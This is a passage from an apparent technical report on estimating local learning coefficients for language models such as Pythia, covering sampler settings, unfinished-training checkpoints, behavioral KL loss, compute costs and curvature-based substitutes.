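Raising nβ along with γ could make the loss influence the draws again. Ji and colleagues tested this with a more exact sampler, which used gradients from all 128 strings and a Metropolis acceptance test. They sampled seven components at six checkpoints with nβ from 100 to 1 million, and their tightest setting corresponds to a γ of roughly 7 × 10⁵. For each combination, they sampled both the real loss and its quadratic approximation. Both sets of chains passed the convergence checks for the loss in 405 of 630 cases. Most failures came at an nβ of 100,000 or more, where the steepest directions force the sampler to take tiny steps.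 Where the chains converged within the region, the estimate was still nearly proportional to nβ, which indicates that the loss had little effect on the draws. They therefore found no setting at which the chains stayed local, converged and responded strongly to the loss. A better sampler might find one, since each chain had only about 1,000 warm-up steps and 1,000 draws.

### How far the result carries over

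The displacement experiment used plain SGLD, a narrow task and small batches of eight strings. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that preconditioned SGLD is more robust to a poorly chosen step size, so a failure of plain SGLD doesn't necessarily mean the preconditioned version would fail too.

The negative estimates probably carry over least. They depend on a strong gradient term, and the nβ of 636 is large because it counts every scored position as an example. *Dead-Direction Signatures* uses the same library's default rule, which applies n/log n to the batch size and gives an nβ of only 3.8 for batches of eight strings. With that value, the gradient term would be far weaker, although the weights would move just as far.

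The Pythia measurements by Urdshals and colleagues are a better guide to common practice at this scale, because they used preconditioned SGLD and larger batches of ordinary text. They don't report how far the weights moved, but for Pythia-1B, their step size of 3 × 10⁻⁵, 100 steps and γ of 300 give an estimated movement of 0.044 before preconditioning, nearly twice the size of a typical weight. To bring this below half the typical size, preconditioning would have to shrink the step size about twentyfold. This seems unlikely, because preconditioning enlarges the steps for parameters with small gradients, and most single weights in a billion-parameter model have very small gradients.

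A second argument holds however the preconditioning works. Urdshals and colleagues' LLC estimates were in the hundreds at nβ = 30, so the loss of their draws was on average several nats higher than the checkpoint's, against the region's limit of 0.1. Their chains must have left any comparable region, so their LLC curves should be compared with the loss curve in the same way as the full-model curves in the bracket study. Except in the smallest models, these LLC curves rise smoothly during training, much as an inverted loss curve would.

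The estimates may still be useful. They measure how a model responds to a large disturbance, which may well be related to how much the model can be compressed. But this response is a different property from the one the volume law describes, and the theory behind the LLC gives no interpretation of it.

### What to record

A researcher can avoid most of the trouble by finding a safe amount of movement before sampling. Urdshals and colleagues used a suitable test in their compression experiments, adding Gaussian noise to all the weights and finding the noise level at which the loss rose by a set amount, usually 0.5 nats. With a limit of 0.1 nats, the same test gives a rough ceiling for √(εS) and 1/√γ. The test should cover several checkpoints because the size of the weights changes during training. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that this change made their results with equal noise on every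 weight hard to interpret. When they scaled the noise to each weight, models with higher LLC estimates mostly tolerated less of it, as expected.

During the sampling itself, these records would show whether the measurement is local:

- **Movement of each weight tensor, divided by its typical size.** This needs no extra passes through the model. An average over the whole model can hide one small tensor that has moved a long way.
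- **KL divergence from the checkpoint.** It should cover both the data used for sampling and a sample of ordinary text. The loss alone isn't enough, because it can improve while the predictions change completely.
- **Changes in loss and accuracy, with their signs.** A fall in the loss points to fine-tuning or to a checkpoint that isn't at a minimum.
- **A control chain with the same noise and no gradient term.** If the two chains have nearly the same losses, the loss landscape is barely guiding the sampler.
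- **The share of draws inside a stated region.** Readers can then judge the limits for themselves.

The control chain doubles the number of sampling steps, so it makes sense to run it only at a few calibration checkpoints. For a developmental curve, it also helps to plot the estimate next to the loss at each checkpoint, because if the two curves are mirror images, the estimate adds little information beyond the loss.

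### Imposing the region on the draws

Ji and colleagues concluded that tuning the chain wouldn't work and that they had to impose the region on the draws directly. For their main measurements they dropped the chain and used importance weighting. They drew random displacements from a Gaussian centred on the checkpoint, with a small radius r that sets the spread of each model weight relative to its typical size. Draws outside the region got an importance weight of zero, and the rest got e^(−nβK), where K is the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions, which replaces the excess loss. The estimate is nβ times the weighted average of K.

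Suppose two draws have K values of 0.001 and 0.003. At nβ = 100, their weights are 0.90 and 0.74, the weighted average of K is 0.0019, and the estimate is 0.19. At nβ = 10,000, the first draw has about 500 million times the weight of the second, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that draw. With millions of parameters, hardly any random draws land in the region that gets most of the weight at high nβ, and the average becomes meaningless.

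To catch this, they required an effective sample size of at least 100 out of 128 pairs of draws, each pair being a random displacement and its exact opposite. They also required a second statistic to show that a few extreme weights weren't dominating the average. About 55 percent of their combinations of component, checkpoint, radius and inverse temperature passed.

This method has advantages over SGLD because it has no step size, burn-in or minibatch noise, and every draw that counts is known to behave like the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues also used the same random directions at every checkpoint, so differences between checkpoints can't come from using different random directions.

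But it doesn't avoid the problem with the strong pull. The weighting passes its checks only where the weights are nearly equal, so the draws still follow the original Gaussian. In that range, for radii up to 0.1, the estimate was within 0.4 percent of a simple multiple of the summed curvatures. The method makes the measurement local and reliable, but it can't be used to count the directions the data constrain. To count them, Ji and colleagues calculated the estimate from the Fisher information matrix instead of sampling it.

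## Measuring checkpoints that are not at a minimum

The volume law behind the LLC assumes that no point near the checkpoint w* has a lower loss L, where L is the population loss rather than the loss on a sample. If w* is on a slope, the law fails because the parameters with a loss below L(w*) + ε include those downhill of w*. The volume of that downhill region stays above zero as ε shrinks to zero, so the exponent is zero whatever the model has learned. Lau and colleagues also require that no nearby point with the same loss be more degenerate than w*.

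Language-model checkpoints almost never meet these conditions, since even the last one usually comes before the loss has stopped falling. In the middle of a run, the learning rate is also high, and large, noisy steps keep the parameters from settling at a minimum. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls the parameters to a point where the loss and the penalty balance, which isn't a minimum of the loss alone. The data used to measure the loss may also differ from the training data. For example, a model trained on general text can still improve a lot on strings of brackets. Wang and colleagues add that there is no clear way to check whether a checkpoint is at a minimum of the population loss.

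### A checkpoint beside the valley floor

A model with one parameter shows what happens to the estimate. Let the loss be L(u) = (u − b)²/2 and the checkpoint be at u = 0, so that the minimum is a distance b away. Write a for nβ. The localized posterior is then proportional to

exp( −a(u − b)²/2 − γu²/2 )

This is a Gaussian with mean ab/(a + γ) and variance 1/(a + γ). The average loss of the draws is half the variance plus half the squared distance from the mean to b:

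1/(2(a + γ)) + γ²b²/(2(a + γ)²)

Subtracting the checkpoint's loss, b²/2, and multiplying by a gives the estimate:

λ̂ = a/(2(a + γ)) − a²b²(a + 2γ)/(2(a + γ)²)

The first term is the estimate for a checkpoint at the minimum. The second is the effect of the slope, which always lowers the estimate. The table uses a = 30 and γ = 300, the settings Urdshals and colleagues used for their Pythia measurements.

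| Distance b to the minimum | Checkpoint's loss above the minimum | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.05 | 0.00125 | 0.039 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| 0.13 | 0.009 | about 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.059 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −2.6 |

The estimate turns negative once |b| exceeds about 0.13, a point at which the checkpoint is still less than 0.01 nats above the minimum. At b = 1 the draws centre on 0.09, 9 percent of the way to the minimum, because the sampler's gradient steps continue the training. The chains that gave negative estimates on Pythia-1B also gave them on bracket strings.

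A positive estimate can also be wrong. At b = 0.1 it is less than half of what it would be at the minimum, and a reader could not detect the error from the estimate alone.

In a model with many parameters, the contributions of different directions add up. With these settings, one direction with b = 1 cancels the contributions of 56 similar directions that are at their minimum. If the loss falls in a nearly straight line with gradient length |g|, the slope lowers the settled estimate by about a²|g|²/γ, which is 3 for a gradient of length 1 and 300 for a gradient of length 10. Chen and Murfet cite gradient lengths below 10, apart from rare spikes, in the training of models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. Those figures include minibatch noise, so the true slopes are smaller. But estimates for Pythia at these settings are only in the hundreds, so the slope's effect could be sizeable by comparison.

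### What a mid-training estimate could mean

Researchers can compute the estimator at any checkpoint, because Urdshals and colleagues define it at any "parameter point", without requiring a minimum. It can then be treated as a statistic that compares the average loss of nearby parameters with the loss at the checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues provide the best evidence that this statistic is useful. They plotted it over the training of a small language model and used plateaus in the curve to divide training into five stages. In the first four, the model learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases, and then the two parts of a circuit for continuing repeated sequences. Training runs with other random seeds gave similar divisions.

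Their estimates are stable throughout training, but this is weaker support because a strong enough pull makes almost any estimate stable. Without the theorem, the statistic also has no established link to model complexity or to the Bayesian trade-off between loss and λ. A fall in the curve could mean that the model became more degenerate or that the slope became steeper.

A stronger claim is that the estimate approximates the coefficient of a nearby minimum. In the tests on deep linear networks, the estimates also matched the theoretical values at parameters found by training, which may not have been exact minima. In the one-parameter example, the estimate is also close when b is small. At b = 0.03, the slope lowers it by only 5 percent. These results support the claim for networks that have almost finished training, but a language model in mid-training may be much further from a minimum.

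*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect the local learning coefficient (LLC) to matter late in training. It models the movement of the weights as diffusion through a porous material, with the LLC describing the geometry of the low-loss space. In this model, the LLC helps determine how the distance the weights travel grows with time. This relation holds near critical points, where the gradient is zero, but can fail early in training, when the gradient dominates the movement.

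Some researchers argue that networks stay close to critical points because degenerate saddle points are common. But a saddle isn't a minimum, since the loss falls in some directions. With a = 30 and γ = 300, a direction with a curvature of −1 contributes −0.056 to the estimate. At a curvature of −10 or below, the pull toward the checkpoint can no longer hold the chain in place.

Using the level set, meaning all nearby parameters with the same loss as the checkpoint, does not avoid the problem. This approach would measure the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of L(w*) on either side. When the gradient is nonzero, these parameters form a thin layer whose thickness is proportional to ε, so the exponent is 1 regardless of how many parameters the model has.

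Hoogland and colleagues suggest instead that the estimator may be measuring a different loss function, one that has a critical point at the checkpoint. Chen and Murfet's candidate is the loss on their simplified data distribution, which leaves out the weak patterns. A model that has learned common word pairs but few rare names could be at a minimum of this loss while its loss on the full distribution is still falling.

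This would explain why estimates often look sensible in mid-training, but Chen and Murfet's theorem that the sampler behaves almost the same with either loss has demanding conditions. The two losses must have similar gradients around the checkpoint. If the gradient of the simplified loss is zero there, the gradient of the real loss must be small, so the theorem is of little use for a checkpoint on a steep slope. For settings used on Pythia-6.9B (nβ = 10 and γ = 300), the theorem also needs the curvature to stay below 30. Chen and Murfet found no curvature measurements for large transformers, and an image classifier with only 270,000 parameters had a maximum curvature of about 150. They say they have not completely resolved the question.

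Even comparisons between checkpoints, the most cautious use of the estimates, may be unreliable when the checkpoints aren't at a minimum. Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the values, but these checkpoints have no true λ for the order to match. A comparison also requires the effect of the slope to stay about the same. It might not, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which lets the parameters settle closer to the valley floor. In the example, moving from b = 0.1 to b = 0.05 doubles the estimate, although the valley and its λ of 1/2 haven't changed.

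The evidence best supports treating a mid-training LLC estimate as a statistic whose changes need independent explanation, not as the checkpoint's LLC. Even comparisons between checkpoints should include the gradient measured at each one.

### Adjusting the sampler or the baseline

The usual remedy for negative estimates is a stronger pull toward the checkpoint, which works well when the loss falls slowly over a long distance. Suppose the checkpoint is at the minimum along 100 directions with a curvature of 100, but 20 units from the minimum along one direction with a curvature of 0.01. With nβ = 30 and no pull, the chain travels down the flat direction and the estimate is −9.5. With γ = 300, the chain hardly moves along that direction and the estimate is 45.3.

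A steep slope near the checkpoint is harder to deal with. In the one-parameter example with b = 1, raising γ from 300 to 3,000 changes the estimate from −2.6 to −0.29, but no value of γ makes it positive. When the pull is very strong, the estimate is approximately

(nβ/2γ) × (sum of the curvatures − 2nβ|g|²)

so γ affects its size but not its sign. The price of a very strong pull is that the draws hardly respond to the loss at all.

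According to the formula, lowering nβ should help, because the effect of the slope shrinks faster than that of the curvature. At b = 0.2, lowering nβ from 30 to 10 changes the estimate from −0.059 to 0.003. Hoogland and colleagues used about 22 for their language models. Watanabe's rule gives about 72,000 for a million examples, and the estimate above would then turn negative at a distance of only 0.004. But a low nβ also makes the measurement coarser and lets the draws reach higher losses.

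When a chain falls to a lower loss, Lau and colleagues instead recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, reducing the step size and running the chain for longer. Their experience came mostly from deep linear networks, where the checkpoint was at or near a minimum. If the checkpoint is on a slope, these settings leave the sampler freer to continue training the model. With γ = 10, the estimate at b = 1 is −13.7.

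Discarding early draws corrects an underestimate when the checkpoint is at a minimum, because those draws have too low a loss, but it can push the estimate too low when the checkpoint is on a slope, because it removes the draws closest to the checkpoint and leaves those that have moved furthest downhill. Keeping the early draws or stopping the chain early makes the estimate less negative, but the result then depends on how long the chain ran. Lau and colleagues removed a few negative and divergent estimates by hand in their image-classifier experiments and say that this didn't change the curves. If negative estimates were common, removing them would bias the average upward.

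Another remedy is to subtract a different baseline loss, such as the lowest loss found by training further. This prevents negative values if training reaches the minimum. In the example, however, the pull keeps the draws far from that minimum, so the estimate at b = 1 becomes 12.4 instead of 0.045. Also moving the centre of the pull to that minimum would solve this, but the measurement would then describe a model that the original training run may never have reached.

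In the quadratic example, the loss at the average position of the draws is a better baseline because it cancels the effect of the slope exactly and gives 0.045 for every b. Bayesian statisticians use a similar subtraction in the deviance information criterion, which compares models. In a neural network, however, the average of several good parameter settings can be a bad one, especially if the loss valley curves. This baseline would therefore need testing on networks with known coefficients before being used on a language model.

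### Using the checkpoint's own predictions

A more thorough solution is to change the loss so that the checkpoint is at its minimum by construction. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the behavioral loss. It measures how far a network's outputs are from those of the original network on the same inputs. They define it with squared differences and suggest the KL divergence for language models, which gives

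K(w) = average over contexts x of KL( p(·|x, w*) ‖ p(·|x, w) )

K is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative anywhere, so the estimate can't be negative either. In the one-parameter example, the estimate no longer depends on the distance to the correct answer and is 0.045 for every b. Ji and colleagues used this loss in their main measurements on Pythia-1B. When Furman and Lau compared samplers on a small network, they likewise generated the labels from the network itself, which made its parameters an exact minimum.

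For a language model, the loss has to use the checkpoint's full probability distribution at each position. If the researcher draws one token from that distribution as the label, the checkpoint is at a minimum only on average, and a finite sample leaves a small random slope. Using the most probable token as the label doesn't work, because the model can lower the loss by becoming more confident. Storing the full distributions takes a lot of space, about 1.1 gigabytes for the 5,475 scored positions in the bracket study, with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and four bytes per value. The alternative is to recompute them by running the original checkpoint alongside the sampler.

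The main drawback of the behavioral loss is that it changes what the coefficient measures. With the ordinary loss, the coefficient measures how freely the parameters can move without making predictions of real text worse, whereas with the behavioral loss it measures how freely they can move without changing the predictions, including the wrong ones. The behavioral loss therefore distinguishes between two models that have the same average loss but make different mistakes. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the coefficient from the behavioral loss is at least as high as the one from the ordinary loss.

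The measurement also loses its connection to the Bayesian trade-off between accuracy and complexity, because every checkpoint has a behavioral loss of zero. Even an untrained network has a coefficient, which describes how its parameters determine its arbitrary predictions.

Measurements at such checkpoints can still be informative. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues measured the eight attention heads of the first layer together on bracket strings. The estimate rose from 1.07 at step 8,000 to 1.80 at step 32,000 and 3.90 at the end of training. The model's predictions therefore became more sensitive to relative changes in these heads' weights. Determining whether the predictions also improved would require the ordinary loss.

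Some of what the behavioral loss protects may be noise. Bushnaq and colleagues mention transformers trained on modular addition in which removing certain parts improves the loss. The behavioral loss counts those parts as constrained because removing them changes the output. To ignore such small effects, they propose measuring the exponent at a chosen loss level ε instead of taking ε to zero:

λ(ε) = ε × d log V(ε)/dε

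They illustrate this with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where the loss is 0.0002. The exponent is close to 1/4 well above that loss and close to 1/2 well below it. A researcher who treats differences of 0.001 as noise would therefore get a value near 1/4. How to choose ε is still an open problem. One of their suggestions is to use the variation between models trained with different random seeds.

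The behavioral loss is better for finding when a model's internal structure changed, because unfinished training doesn't distort it. The checkpoint is a minimum of this loss, but the draws can still move far from the checkpoint, so the researcher has to check how far they move.

### Telling a slope from a bad step size

In a quadratic valley, a bad step size can make the estimate too high or too low, but not negative at a true minimum. The loss trace often shows which problem is present:

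| Loss trace | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Falls smoothly below the baseline in every chain | The checkpoint is on a slope |
| Rises briefly, then sinks to a lower level | The slope is gentle |
| Stays level, then drops in one chain | The chain escaped to a better solution |
| Spikes, grows rapidly or becomes NaN | The step size is too large |
| Is still rising slowly at the end | The step size is too small or the chain too short |
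| Is below the baseline at the first draw | The baseline used different data, or the minibatches are noisy |

The brief rise occurs because noise spreads the draws out twice as fast as the gradient shifts their average. In the one-parameter example with nβ = 30, the rise appears when |b| is below about 0.18, and at larger distances the loss falls from the start. In a large model, slow movement along flat directions can hide this pattern, so a checkpoint may not be at a minimum even if its trace lacks the pattern.

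Further runs can settle doubtful cases. One uses a tenth of the step size and ten times as many steps. If the loss still falls by the same amount, the slope is the cause. If spikes disappear, the original step size caused them. Another check is the acceptance probability of an exact sampler, which Lau and colleagues aim to keep between 0.9 and 0.95 on average. A much lower value suggests numerical error. A high value with a falling loss suggests a slope.

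Another test is to switch to the behavioral loss while keeping the same settings and random noise. This removes the initial slope, but a step that is too large will usually still cause trouble. Finally, the researcher can evaluate the draws on new text from the same source. If the loss falls there too, the checkpoint isn't at a minimum of the population loss. If it falls only on the sampled text, the chain is fitting those particular examples, and a larger sample should reduce the problem.

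## What a measurement costs and how the cost is cut

The best public figure for a large model comes from Urdshals and colleagues, who report that one LLC estimate on Pythia-6.9B took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a data-centre GPU with 141 gigabytes of memory. They ran four chains of 100 steps, with 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens at each step, for a total of 26 million tokens. For each token, the forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter and the backward pass about four more, so the estimate takes roughly 10¹⁸ operations. Measuring the baseline loss adds less than 1 percent.

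That is 86 trillion operations per second, about a tenth of the H200's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Well-tuned training code usually reaches a third of the peak or more, so better software could probably make the measurement a few times faster.

Estimates for all 154 checkpoints would take about 540 GPU-hours, or three weeks on one GPU. That would cost about $1,600 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Because sampling uses about as much compute per token as training, the whole curve would take about 1.3 percent of the compute used to train the model.

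These figures exclude the search for settings, and they are low partly because the chains stop long before the roughly 3,300 steps required for the flattest directions without preconditioning. With chains of that length, each estimate would take 117 hours and the curve would take 18,000 GPU-hours, or 45 percent of the training compute.

### Memory

A preconditioned sampler stores four values for every parameter. For Pythia-6.9B, these take 110 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers and leave about 30 for everything else. The model's output scores for one batch of 32 sequences would take another 13 gigabytes. Processing the batch in pieces and adding up the gradients avoids storing all the scores at once and gives the same step.

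Moving the stored checkpoint to the computer's main memory frees 28 gigabytes of GPU memory. The sampler then has to copy the checkpoint to the GPU at every step, which takes about half a second on a fast connection. This delay is small compared with the roughly 31 seconds that each step of the Pythia-6.9B measurement takes.

### Projections to larger models

The table below gives estimates, calculated by scaling up the Pythia-6.9B figure in proportion to the number of parameters that process each token. The calculation assumes the same 26 million tokens and the same efficiency.

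| Model | Memory, 32-bit | H200s to hold it | One estimate, GPU-hours | 154 checkpoints, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 110 GB | 1 | 3.5 | 540 |
| 70 billion parameters | 1.1 TB | At least 8 | 36 | 5,500 |
| 1 trillion, all used for every token | 16 TB | At least 114 | 510 | 78,000 |
| 1 trillion, 32 billion used per token | 16 TB | At least 114 | 16 | 2,500 |

The measurement now takes a smaller share of training compute because developers train on much more text. K2-V2, an open 70-billion-parameter model, processed about 12 trillion tokens in training. A curve of 154 estimates would take 0.03 percent of the model's training compute, or about 1 percent with chains 33 times as long.

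However, the assumption of a fixed number of tokens may be too optimistic. Across the Pythia models, the step size shrank roughly in proportion to the parameter count. If it has to keep shrinking this way and γ stays fixed, the number of steps needed to settle grows with model size, and total compute grows with the square of model size. An estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model would then take about 360 GPU-hours instead of 36, even if the 100-step chains on Pythia-6.9B were long enough.

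### Mixture-of-experts models and low precision

The last row of the table describes Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many MLP blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. This reduces compute but not memory, because the sampler has to perturb every expert. Instella-MoE uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters per token, so an estimate would take about 40 percent of the operations needed for Pythia-6.9B, but 2.3 times the memory, or 256 gigabytes.

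Routing also makes the sampling harder. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, the average expert processes only 2,048 of the 65,536 tokens in a batch, so its gradient is much noisier. A small change in the router's weights can send a token to a different expert and make the loss jump. The theory that Urdshals and colleagues use requires an analytic loss, which can't have jumps. Keeping each token on the experts it was routed to at the checkpoint would remove the jumps, but the sampling would leave out any effect of the parameters on routing.

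To save memory, some developers release models with only 8 or 4 bits per weight. A sampler has to expand these weights to higher precision before it can take small steps. Even 16 bits can be too few. A typical weight in Pythia-1B is about 0.024, and near that value the numbers that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can represent are 0.00012 apart. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) sampled Pythia models in this format in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, to measure how the losses on different texts vary together. Their step size of 5 × 10⁻⁶ gives noise of about 0.002 per step before preconditioning, which is 18 times the gap, so rounding should do little harm. With a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, the noise would be less than a tenth of the gap and nearly every update would round to zero.

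It is safer to keep the sampled weights in 32 bits and do the large matrix multiplications in 16 bits. The average loss also needs 32 bits, because neighbouring bfloat16 values between 2 and 4 nats are 0.016 apart, and at nβ = 1,000 that gap changes the LLC estimate by 16. Ji and colleagues were more cautious and used 64-bit arithmetic for their main measurements on Pythia-1B.

### Sampling one component at a time

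Sampling a single component saves most of the memory. An MLP block in Pythia-6.9B has about 134 million parameters, so sampling it takes about 29 gigabytes plus working space, compared with 110 for the full model. Each step also takes only a third to two-thirds as much compute, depending on the layer, because the backward pass has to reach the component but can skip the gradients of all other weights. Layers below the component never change, so their outputs on a fixed set of texts can be stored and reused.

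The saving disappears when a researcher wants to measure every component. Pythia-6.9B has 1,056 components. At half the full compute for each, one checkpoint would take about 1,850 GPU-hours, and all 154 checkpoints would take 285,000, or seven times the compute of the original training run. Sampling each of the 32 layers as a whole would need 33 times fewer runs but couldn't distinguish the heads within a layer.

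Separate runs also miss redundancy between components. In the loss (u + v)², u and v each have an LLC of 1/2 alone, but their joint LLC is also 1/2 because they share a single constraint, which adding the separate values counts twice. Ji and colleagues found that the joint estimate for the eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer was 5.8 percent below the sum of the separate estimates. Their draws were so close to the checkpoint that the estimate was nearly a sum of curvatures, which adds up across components almost by definition. The gap could be much larger with draws that depended more on the loss.

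A compromise is to sample only one type of weight throughout the model. Kreer and colleagues sampled only the attention weights in most of their language-model experiments. These make up about a third of the parameters in a standard transformer layer, so the extra copies take about a third of the space, but the measurement leaves out whatever the model stores in its MLP blocks.

### Shorter chains and less text

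Urdshals and colleagues halved the chain length for models of 1 billion parameters and more, which halves the compute needed. Whether a shorter chain is acceptable depends on what the draws are for. Kreer and colleagues ran five chains on Pythia-2.8B, each with 100 burn-in steps and 1,000 draws, and found that the losses on related words, such as translations and synonyms, tend to rise and fall together. They report that 100 to 1,000 draws in total are enough for interpretable results of this kind.

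Finding which words go together is less demanding than measuring an LLC, though. A chain that has covered only part of its range may already show that two losses move together, even if its average loss is still far too low. The long chains on Pythia-2.8B used a step size of 8 × 10⁻⁷ and a γ of 7,000. With these settings, the flattest directions need about 540 steps before preconditioning. One of the shorter versions would have needed 200 steps but ran for only 100.

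Running one chain instead of four uses a quarter of the compute, but it at least doubles the sampling error and leaves no other chains to compare it with. Running the four chains on separate GPUs finishes sooner but uses the same number of GPU-hours.

Shorter sequences save more compute. In their scaling test, Kreer and colleagues cut or padded every text to 150 tokens, about a fourteenth of the 2,048 used in the 3.5-hour measurement. But an attention head that copies a name from 500 tokens earlier has nothing to copy in a text this short, so the measurement can't detect how much that ability constrains the head's weights.

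A narrow dataset can be smaller still. Ji and colleagues used 128 bracket strings totaling 16,384 tokens, a quarter of a single batch in the Pythia-6.9B measurement, which made it feasible to measure 22,176 combinations of component and checkpoint. The result may not carry over to ordinary text. On natural text with brackets, where they had not identified the circuit, the rank correlation with ablation at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

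With so little data, minibatches may not save compute. *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues, 2026) compares the compute that minibatch and full-dataset Langevin samplers need to reach the same accuracy. Minibatches need less in most cases, but the full dataset can need less when it is small and the batches are much smaller still. The crossover is at around one divided by the target error, measured in examples. For an error of 0.01, that is about 100 examples, so a set of 128 strings is near the crossover and the Pile is far above it. The theory gives only the scale of the crossover, and the experiments used a simple Gaussian model.

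### Reusing one set of draws

Taking many measurements from the same draws saves compute because the chain runs only once. The standard software for this is DevInterp, a Python library from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to AI alignment. Version 2.0 stores the loss on every token at every draw, so researchers can do several analyses later from a single run.

DevInterp still needs a separate sampling run for each component when it computes susceptibilities, because fixing different weights changes the distribution being sampled. The forward passes over the texts of interest can also take more compute than the chain. In the scaling test by Kreer and colleagues, they took about four times as much as the gradient steps. Recording only every tenth step would cut the compute for these passes tenfold and lose little information, since neighbouring draws are similar.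 The library has a setting for the number of steps between recorded draws.

The library supports more than 85 types of model from Hugging Face, and its example script measures Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. Users can restrict sampling to a layer, an attention head, an MLP block or the embeddings, but the listed options don't include individual experts. Users can also supply a custom loss that returns one value per token, so they could use the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions. The project description doesn't mention splitting a model across GPUs, which a 70-billion-parameter model would require.

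### Sampling in fewer dimensions

Low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method, could also reduce the memory a sampler needs. It adds a product BA of two thin matrices, called an adapter, to each weight matrix and trains only A and B. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. A sampler that updated only A and B would need almost no memory beyond the model itself.

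*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) applies Bayesian inference to adapters of this kind. It uses variational inference, which fits a simple distribution instead of running a sampling chain, and doesn't estimate LLCs. There seems to be no published LLC sampler that works in an adapter's parameters.

Such a sampler would also measure something different. For example, two weights with the loss u₁² + u₂² have λ = 1. If an adapter writes them as u₁ = ba₁ and u₂ = ba₂, the loss becomes b²(a₁² + a₂²), and λ at the point where b, a₁ and a₂ are all zero is 1/2. The adapter has added a degeneracy, because a₁ and a₂ don't affect the loss when b is zero. Fixing A at random values and sampling only B avoids this, but then the LLC can't exceed half the number of parameters in B, however complex the model is.

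Some evidence suggests that a few directions can be enough for fine-tuning. Urdshals and colleagues cite earlier work in which adjusting 200 parameters fine-tuned a 335-million-parameter model to within 90 percent of full fine-tuning performance. They add that nobody knows how this relates to the effective dimension of the pretrained model. Adapter sampling therefore makes the most sense for models fine-tuned with adapters, where A and B are the parameters that training changed.

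Curvature measures avoid long chains altogether, but they need their own checks.

### Compute or calibration

For a single curve per model, finding and validating the settings is now harder than paying for the compute. Kreer and colleagues warn that calibration can take longer than the measurement itself. For a small image classifier, they tried four values of nβ and five of γ. Running the same grid on Pythia-6.9B, with four step sizes for each combination at each of three calibration checkpoints, would take 240 runs and 840 GPU-hours, compared with 540 GPU-hours for the whole curve.

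The search is also difficult when compute is plentiful. In another test, Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a model small enough to run on a laptop, 100 times on random halves of a dataset and tried to predict the resulting losses from sampled draws. After a wide search over settings, their best predictions had an average correlation of 0.11 with the real losses, compared with 0.22 for an established curvature-based method and 0.20 for simply comparing gradients. The standard deviations were 0.11 to 0.13, so the ranking is uncertain.

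Retraining showed the true losses in that experiment, but there is no comparable way to check an LLC estimate for a transformer. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, the only known way to calculate an LLC exactly is resolution of singularities, a procedure from algebraic geometry that is intractable for most models. Using more compute to run longer chains can reduce the noise, but it can't show which γ or nβ gives the right value.

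Money is also becoming less of an obstacle. Researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute have founded Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million for several lines of alignment research. At $3 per GPU-hour, the table's curve for a trillion-parameter model would cost about $230,000, even if every token used all the parameters. But compute is still the main limit on measuring every component at every checkpoint.

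Fewer checkpoints with longer chains are probably the better choice for a researcher with a small budget. Running 3,300-step chains on twenty checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B would take about 2,300 GPU-hours and cost roughly $7,000, and the chains would be long enough to test for convergence.

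## Hessian and Fisher measures as cheaper substitutes

When the samples stay close to the checkpoint, an LLC estimate is nearly a sum of curvatures, which a researcher can compute without running a sampling chain. This saves compute and removes the need to choose a step size and burn-in period or check convergence, but it misses anything the LLC measures beyond curvature.

### Five summaries of curvature

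Each eigenvalue μ of the Hessian gives the curvature of the loss in one independent direction. For the ordinary loss, some eigenvalues can be negative at a checkpoint where training is unfinished, and they then cancel against positive ones in a sum. The Fisher information matrix has no negative eigenvalues at any stage of training, because it is the Hessian of the behavioral loss, the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. Adam's stored running averages of squared gradients require no extra computation, but they are an imperfect substitute for the Fisher because they depend on the tokens that actually came next, so they also grow when the model predicts badly.

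The table shows five ways to summarize the eigenvalues, each calculated for a model with four directions, whose eigenvalues are 100, 1, 0.01 and 0.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Sum of the eigenvalues | 101.01 |
| Largest eigenvalue | Curvature of the steepest direction | 100 |
| Rank | Number of nonzero eigenvalues | 3 |
| Log-determinant | Sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues | −∞ |
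| Effective number of parameters | Sum of nβμ/(nβμ + γ) | 1.5 at nβ/γ = 1 |

The effective number of parameters, which goes back to David MacKay's 1992 work, is twice the LLC estimate that a settled chain gives in a quadratic valley. It is therefore roughly proportional to the trace when nβ/γ is small and approaches the rank when nβ/γ is large. In the example, it rises from 1.5 to 2.5 as nβ/γ goes from 1 to 100, and it approaches 3 as nβ/γ grows further.

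### Computing them without the matrix

An attention head in Pythia-1B has 2.1 million parameters, so its Fisher matrix has 4.4 trillion entries and would fill 35 terabytes at eight bytes per entry. An MLP block's matrix would fill 9 petabytes. But these measures need only products of the matrix with a vector. Such a product describes how the gradient changes when the parameters move along the vector. Automatic differentiation computes it exactly without forming the matrix, using roughly as much computation as two gradients.

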